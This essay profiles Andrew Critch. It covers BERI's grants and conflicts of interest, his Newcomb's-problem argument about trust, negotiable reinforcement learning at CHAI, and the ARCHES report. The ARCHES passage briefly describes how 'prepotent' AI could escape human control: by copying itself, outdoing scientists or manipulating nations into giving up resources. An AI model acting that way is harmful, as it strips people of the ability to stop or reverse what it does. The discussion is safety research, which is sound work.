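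BERI also began to fund individuals. In 2018 it set aside $750,000 for people whose projects would need less supervision than a contractor's. A full-time grantee could receive up to $300,000 a year, including at most $150,000 in salary. BERI expected some projects to fail and accepted this if the grantee explained what had gone wrong. However, it reserved the right to ask for the money back if a grantee had not made a strong effort and little had been learned from the failure. One reader objected that people would hesitate to take time away from a job if they might have to repay the grant 6 or 12 months later. BERI replied that repayment was very unlikely and offered regular check-ins to anyone who was worried.

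### Who was checking?

It is unclear how much BERI depended on personal connections for these grants. One of the Long-Term Future Fund manager's reasons for the first grant was "I know Critch and believe he can make this happen." The manager also admitted doing little to check whether someone else would have funded BERI, the test BERI applied to its own projects.

Personal knowledge is legitimate evidence about a charity that is a few weeks old, because there is little else to go on. The grant was small, the manager liked the idea itself, and the plan was to see after a year or two how helpful BERI had been. But someone with an equally good idea but no connection to the manager would have found it harder to get the same grant.

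BERI's own grants raise a more serious concern, because they were much larger. CFAR and MIRI, where Critch had worked, received 87% of the money in the table. The main client for BERI's services was the centre where Critch was starting a new job. In April 2018, a few months after BERI's $800,000 grant to CFAR, CFAR's Anna Salamon joined BERI as a volunteer to run a new community initiative. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, but when a director's former employers receive most of the grant money, outsiders want to know who else examined the decision.

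The choice of recipients is fairly easy to defend. Few organisations worked on existential risk from AI, and Critch knew the strengths and weaknesses of two of them from the inside. Open Philanthropy had criticised both but was still funding them too. Tallinn has also given MIRI $1,631,447 under his own name, so he might well have supported it without Critch's advice. The size of the venue grant is harder to defend on these grounds, because CFAR's workshops had never shown a clear effect on reasoning and its value depended largely on recruitment.

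BERI responded to the general concern. In October 2017 Critch posted on its blog about growth, ethics and responsiveness, and in January 2018 BERI set up a separate entity, the BERI Support Fund. Rice wrote that the fund increased oversight of grantmaking, but added "(how?)".

BERI was more concrete about how it would award individual grants. It promised an anonymous selection committee of at least three people, with at least 21% of them from outside BERI. A committee of three or four would need one outsider and a committee of five would need two (one in five is only 20%), so outsiders could be in the minority. Anonymity protects the members from lobbying by applicants, but it also prevents anyone else from checking whether the members know the winners.

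### Deserving trust

The ethical argument in the October post relied on an idea that Critch had explained on his blog earlier that year. In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, he argued that a person can have reason to honour somebody's trust even when betrayal would go unpunished and undiscovered. A second post in May gave a less mathematical version. In it he wrote that his work could have broad consequences, and that he wanted to know for himself that it deserved the trust society had already placed in it.

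The argument starts from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a very good predictor whom Critch calls Newcomb. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take A alone or both boxes. Yesterday Newcomb scanned your brain and put the million in A only if he predicted you would take A alone.

| | Newcomb predicted A alone | Newcomb predicted both |
|---|---|---|
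| **You take A alone** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever column you are in, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But if Newcomb predicts accurately, people who take A alone leave with $1 million and people who take both leave with $1,000.

Critch then makes the boxes transparent. An accurate Newcomb will never show you the million if you would take both boxes on seeing it, even though leaving the $1,000 behind seems absurd at that point. Critch adds that you should also be someone who would take A alone if it were empty. Newcomb then cannot show you an empty box without making a false prediction, so you will see the million.

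People are much worse predictors than Newcomb, so Critch considers a version in which Newcomb is certain to be right only 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. The random guesses fill the box equally often whatever kind of person you are, so they don't affect the comparison. In the 10% of cases where Newcomb is certain to be right, being someone who takes only A gains you $1 million. That averages $100,000 over all cases, while leaving the other box costs you $1,000. By the same arithmetic, you would still gain on average if Newcomb's predictions were reliable just over one time in a thousand.

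Critch thinks trust often involves someone forming an opinion of you, giving you an opportunity because of it, and then being unable to stop you from taking advantage of them. If their opinion depended at all on what you would do next, loyalty was one of the conditions for getting the opportunity. The Long-Term Future Fund was in roughly this position when it decided it knew Critch well enough to pay him.

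Causal decision theorists reject this conclusion. They hold that a rational person chooses the act with the best effects, and taking one box cannot affect what Newcomb did yesterday. If you can see the million through the glass, taking both boxes will certainly give you $1,001,000. They can agree that it would have paid to become a one-boxer before the brain scan. They would say one-boxers are richer because Newcomb rewards people in advance for a choice that is irrational when the time comes.

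Critch answers that the two-boxer is too sure of standing in front of the real boxes. To predict you, Newcomb may have imagined you in front of the boxes, and the imagined you would see the same million. You might therefore be the imagined version, whose choice decides what goes into the real box. Critch puts the chance that you are the real one at 50%. Taking only box A then has a 50% chance of securing $1 million for the real you and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Even a causal reasoner should therefore take only A, provided that the imagined person cares what the real one gets.

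Even if you know you are conscious and the imagined version of you is not, your decision cannot depend on that difference. If your rule is "take both if I am conscious", Newcomb can predict you only by working out what you do when you believe you are conscious.

This is a strong answer when the predictor works by reproducing your reasoning, but people usually judge each other by past conduct, reputation and manner. If a funder looks only at a person's record, there may be no imagined version of that person facing the choice, and the causal decision theorist's objection stands. The 10% in Critch's example is also more demanding than it looks, because the funder has to be more likely to make the offer to someone who will prove loyal than to someone who looks the same but will not. Guessing better than chance about people in general isn't enough, and a skilled deceiver can remove the difference.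 The difference needed depends on the stakes. If an opportunity is worth $10,000 and betrayal would bring another $5,000, then on this argument loyalty earns more on average only if it makes the offer more than one and a half times as likely, for example 31% instead of 20%.

The argument gives a director of BERI a reason not to betray donors deliberately, but conflicts of interest mostly affect people who believe they are being fair. Someone who sincerely wants to deserve trust may still overrate an organisation he helped to found. Outside review can correct this kind of error, so the Support Fund and the selection committee were more relevant to the grants than Newcomb's problem was.

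### After Critch

BERI was a large grantmaker only briefly. In an announcement reposted in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, it said that one or more separate teams would take over its role in Tallinn's grants to charities. Critch was to oversee the change and would probably continue to advise Tallinn independently. According to *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (2019), the new fund was taking over much of this work by autumn 2019 and planned to give away $1 million to $2 million in that grant round.

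Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI returned to focusing on free services for university groups, and Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 to set up new collaborations.

The split separated BERI from Tallinn's grants, but the question about Critch's connections remained. In 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $799,000 to CHAI and $247,000 to BERI for its work with CHAI, as CHAI (2020) announced. Critch worked full-time at CHAI, had founded BERI and was involved in running the fund. He designed a system for the fund in which a team of recommenders assesses applications, so decisions depend less on one person than they did at BERI in 2017. BERI now has more formal safeguards too. Its *Transparency* page includes bylaws with a conflict-of-interest policy, as well as annual reports and audited accounts for 2020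 to 2023.

By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. A further $100,000 came from the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After the exchange collapsed, BERI returned all the money it had received from FTX.

BERI's core staff stayed very small. BERI (2024) reported that it had grown from one full-time person to two in 2023, while BERI worked with 37 university groups. Its other employees and contractors worked inside those groups. In *BERI is Hiring*, the deputy director, Elizabeth, reported spending 35% of her time directly on the university collaborations, for example on hiring rounds, purchases and reimbursements, 23% on management and administration, and 15% on finance. Whether a project would have happened without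 BERI is the right test, and the one Critch set in 2017. Elizabeth wrote that BERI had many examples of projects that would not have, but her post was a job advertisement and named none of them.

By 2026 BERI had spent more than $33 million on its programmes and supported over 550 researchers, staff, contractors and grantees. Besides helping university groups, it provides a legal and financial home for independent projects. The demand suggests that Critch was right about how universities spend money, and that the problem was not limited to Berkeley. Critch is still BERI's volunteer president. His website lists his time commitment as about an hour a month in one place and an hour a week in another.

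## Research and teaching at CHAI

Stuart Russell launched CHAI in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, as MIRI reported in its newsletter that year. The grant was about 11 times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that year.

CHAI's approach starts from the difficulty of writing down what a person wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed in 2016, a human and a robot play a game as teammates. Both are scored according to the human's wishes, but only the human knows those wishes. The robot has to work them out by watching the human, who may help by teaching, such as by doing a task slowly. A robot that is unsure of its goal also has a reason to accept correction.

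Critch worked at CHAI full-time until 2021 and later part-time. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he left MIRI. The change was gradual. MIRI (2017) still called him a research fellow when it announced his new paper that January, and the May version of the paper listed both organisations under his name.

In autumn 2018, Critch taught a Berkeley computer science course, CS 294-149, called Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. On his website, he cites the course as an example of what he wants to work on with students and faculty, including how to structure a society with powerful AI systems.

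### Two owners, one machine

The robot in Russell's game serves one person. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what a machine should do for two owners who want different things and disagree about the facts. The owners might be a couple with a household robot, or two countries with an extremely powerful AI system. If the countries cannot agree on how a shared system would treat them, each may build its own and race the other, which leaves less time for safety. Critch hoped easier bargaining would make a race less likely.

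The owners should want a policy that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi had shown what such a policy looks like when the owners share the same beliefs. The machine gives each owner's utility, a number for how much they value an outcome, a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. Critch proved that if the owners' beliefs differ, the weights have to change. Whenever the machine observes something, it multiplies each owner's weight by the probability, p, that the owner had given to that observation. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

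new w₁ = w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the machine will observe rain today, and Bob thinks 30%. If it rains, each weight is multiplied by that person's forecast, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for Bob. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives Alice a weight of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. This calculation determines whose wishes count for more, and it uses the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule in odds form, which Critch wanted every competent person to know.

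In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) explain rewarding good forecasting with power as a bet. Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 might bet $100 on it, even if nothing else they care about depends on the answer. Each expects to win, so both would prefer a policy that includes the bet, and a policy that leaves it out is not Pareto optimal.

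In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. With equal fixed weights, the robot always splits the cake, and each owner gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

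They cannot both be right to expect 27. Whatever the true chance of red, the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while splitting the cake gives them 40 in total. The bet looks better to both only because their beliefs contradict each other. Those beliefs are enough to get two suspicious parties to sign, which was Critch's aim, but they don't show that the deal will leave the parties better off.

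### Would the loser keep to the deal?

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with a separate goal for each owner. The first owner believed the machine's moves always succeeded. The second believed it slipped 20% of the time. When moves did always succeed, the machine first headed for the second owner's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards the first owner's. On slippery ice, its first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could raise it.

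Desai and colleagues worried that a losing owner might want to end the cooperation. At each step they ran 100 simulations based on the losing owner's beliefs to estimate how much that owner could still expect to gain. The second owner's expectations stayed high until the machine turned, and then fell sharply. This owner need not conclude that they were wrong, because eight moves in a row succeed about 17% of the time even on slippery ice (0.8⁸). To that owner, the machine has handed control to the other side after some bad luck.

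The experiment did not give the owners a way to leave. Pareto optimality only guarantees that no other policy would have looked better to both at the start, so the parties need something such as an enforceable contract to hold the loser to the deal. Two countries, the case that motivated the research, might not be able to arrange this, although a couple could.

Critch had listed other gaps in 2017. The theorem does not account for what each owner could get without a deal, and a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. Owners may also have reasons to misstate their beliefs. In the cake example, suppose Alice pretends to be undecided about the colour while Bob is honest. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.36 and the robot splits the cake, as it does whenever her weight is between a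 third and two-thirds. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest.

The reviewers for NeurIPS (2018), formerly NIPS, liked the paper but raised similar doubts. One found it "conceptually genius" but thought that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side, and that they may be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought the method would discourage cheating, since owners gain by supplying a model that predicts well, but the cake example shows that this is not always true.

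### From one machine to many

Critch then spent about two years on a much broader report with David Krueger, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 directions for technical research and described how each might reduce the risk of human extinction and what harm it might do.

They wrote about "prepotent" AI. AI is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. AI might become prepotent by copying itself very quickly, by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, or by manipulating nations into giving up their resources. They used this idea rather than superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human minds at practically everything,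 because less capable AI could also be fatal. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond. When CHAI (2020) announced the report, it described prepotence as a weaker property than superintelligence and likely to arrive sooner.

Critch and Krueger argued that prepotent AI would probably make the Earth unsurvivable unless people worked to make the AI safe. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. They compared an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers do not pick systems at random, and Critch and Krueger acknowledged they could not say how much care would be enough.

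The report's other main idea is to classify delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved, from one person directing one system ("single/single") to many people directing many systems ("multi/multi"). Critch and Krueger thought that most technical safety research had focused on the single/single case, and that even if it succeeded, the world would not stay in that state for long. Outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system, its creators might disagree about how to use it, and companies would sell copies or imitate it. A catastrophe might then result from the combined actions of several groups. For example, one group could deploy a system that lacks some crucial ability, and another could publish an algorithm that supplies it. If the first group's system found the algorithm, it could become prepotent.

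People might handle all this without new technical research. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But competing trading algorithms contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, and AI could bring such interactions to many more areas of life. Critch and Krueger did not predict which example the future would resemble, but they thought it wise to work on multi/multi problems before society became unstable enough to need the solutions.

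### Ranking the research

In November 2020 Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave his own, "entirely subjective" scores to ten existing fields. All are out of 10:

| Field | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making AI decisions understandable) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 |
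| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Training many AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness to new situations | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Agent foundations was MIRI's speciality, and Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in it happened there. He rated it the best field for learning to think about existential risk because its researchers question assumptions that others take for granted. He gave it only 3 for helpfulness because people could misuse the results. For example, companies might use a deep understanding of decision-making to manipulate the public. He wanted researchers to apply the theory to fields such as interpretability and fairness.

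Critch gave preference learning, the field closest to CHAI's founding idea, a 1 for helpfulness. He argued that progress in getting AI to do what its user wants mostly leads companies to release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time for treaties. He compared this worry to one he had in 2011, when he came to expect that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research. That earlier worry led him to cofound CFAR. Now he expected alignment to take off and create a need for research on how AI systems fit into society, though many alignment researchers thought it was too soon to consider this.

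He gave high scores to the fields he thought would help governments. Companies can resist a rule by claiming that nobody knows how to comply with it, and this claim is more believable if the necessary methods are still ten years away. Critch therefore thought computer scientists could do the most for existential safety by anticipating what society would demand of AI in the next 10 to 30 years and showing that it was feasible.

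### The case for aligning one system first

Some of the best-known alignment researchers disagreed in the comments. Paul Christiano, whose hunch had helped inspire Critch's theorem at MIRI, thought the ordinary argument for alignment still worked. Future AI may be much more competent than people and pursue things nobody wants, and this is less likely if developers can control what it tries to do. Critch had conceded that alignment was useful as a metaphor for the larger problem. Christiano replied, "This isn't really a metaphor, it's a direct path for impact." He added that firms and governments could use aligned AI too, and that AI systems representing different people could deal with each other in markets and democracies.

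Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed that aligning AI only with individual users could let a small minority take absolute power. But Kosoy argued that if even that kind of alignment failed, the future would contain "virtually nothing of value to us". Kosoy thought the choice of which problem to work on first depended on how hard each was and how much progress would happen anyway, and wanted more detailed arguments on both points.

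In reply to Christiano, Critch wrote that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial, because otherwise people would fight over what each system was doing and for whom. He thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems having the wrong goals.

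Much of the disagreement is about how better alignment methods would affect a company's plans. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better methods would change the release date but hardly affect how safe the released system is. Christiano thought companies would trade reliability against other qualities, in which case better methods would also make the released systems safer. Critch's assumption is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much weaker for faults that testing does not reveal, because a company cannot wait for reliability it cannot measure. A commenter called Nisan raised a related doubt about whether a product good enough to pass internal review and avoid lawsuits would be aligned well enough to be safe.

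Rohin Shah argued that preference learning should score better even by Critch's own standard. If a government demands that chatbots never trick people into thinking they are human, engineers need a way to train chatbots to comply, including in new situations. Those are the problems of preference learning and robustness, the two fields Critch ranked last. The objection seems right, and it suggests that Critch scored both fields too low. It does not undermine his case for computational social choice, since someone still has to decide which demands to make.

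Daniel Filan questioned whether serving society's demands was safe in itself, because established companies often capture their regulators and many rules are unjust. Critch answered that early rules such as Europe's data protection law were valuable because they got governments started on deciding what AI systems may do with information about people. He agreed with Filan that researchers should work only on legitimate demands.

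### Advice to newcomers

Critch also thought too few people could do this work. In early 2018 Raymond Arnold published *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a paraphrase of several conversations. Critch said he was struggling to be useful to people like Russell, who could speak to governments and industry. He had more to do in the next six months than he had time for, and he could not delegate it because hardly anyone understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations.

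Critch advised people thinking of donating to quit their jobs if they had enough savings to live comfortably for three years, study AI full-time, work out what to do, and do it. He expected the study to take between six months and two years. He meant this for people who could already direct their own learning and were not in the middle of something equally important.

Critch also suggested spending half an hour considering whether a problem deserves four hours, then using the four hours to decide whether it deserves a week. He advised people to write down their plans and show them to two to four people who think differently. If all of them agreed that a plan made sense, he thought it was probably worth trying. He thought there might be only ten years left, so he recommended paying for taxis, food deliveries and assistants to save time.

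Some readers doubted the urgency. Arnold had written that everyone's AGI forecasts should have shortened over the previous two years. One commenter replied that the big surprises had come in 2015 and early 2016 and that the deep learning boom might soon end, and Arnold partly agreed. The boom continued, and Critch's expectation of serious changes within ten years has held up well.

The objections about people's welfare have held up better. A commenter described "a cadre of depressed rationalists in Berkeley" who were already trying to live like this. When everyone in a social circle admires work on AI risk, failing at it damages a person's self-esteem, so the commenter recommended studying far away from the others. But a software developer in the American Bible Belt was worried about being isolated, with nobody nearby to discuss ideas with and no idea when to approach researchers. Matthew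 Graves, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, told the developer to contact researchers too early rather than too late, and to pick an interesting problem before trying to learn everything.

Another reader objected that the plan favors people who have savings and can tolerate isolation, which have little to do with research ability, and that it asks individuals to take risks for everyone else's benefit. Arnold answered that Critch had not been describing how the whole field should grow. In Arnold's view, working with a mentor would be better, but there were too few mentors, and people who could manage without one might later run the projects that trained others.
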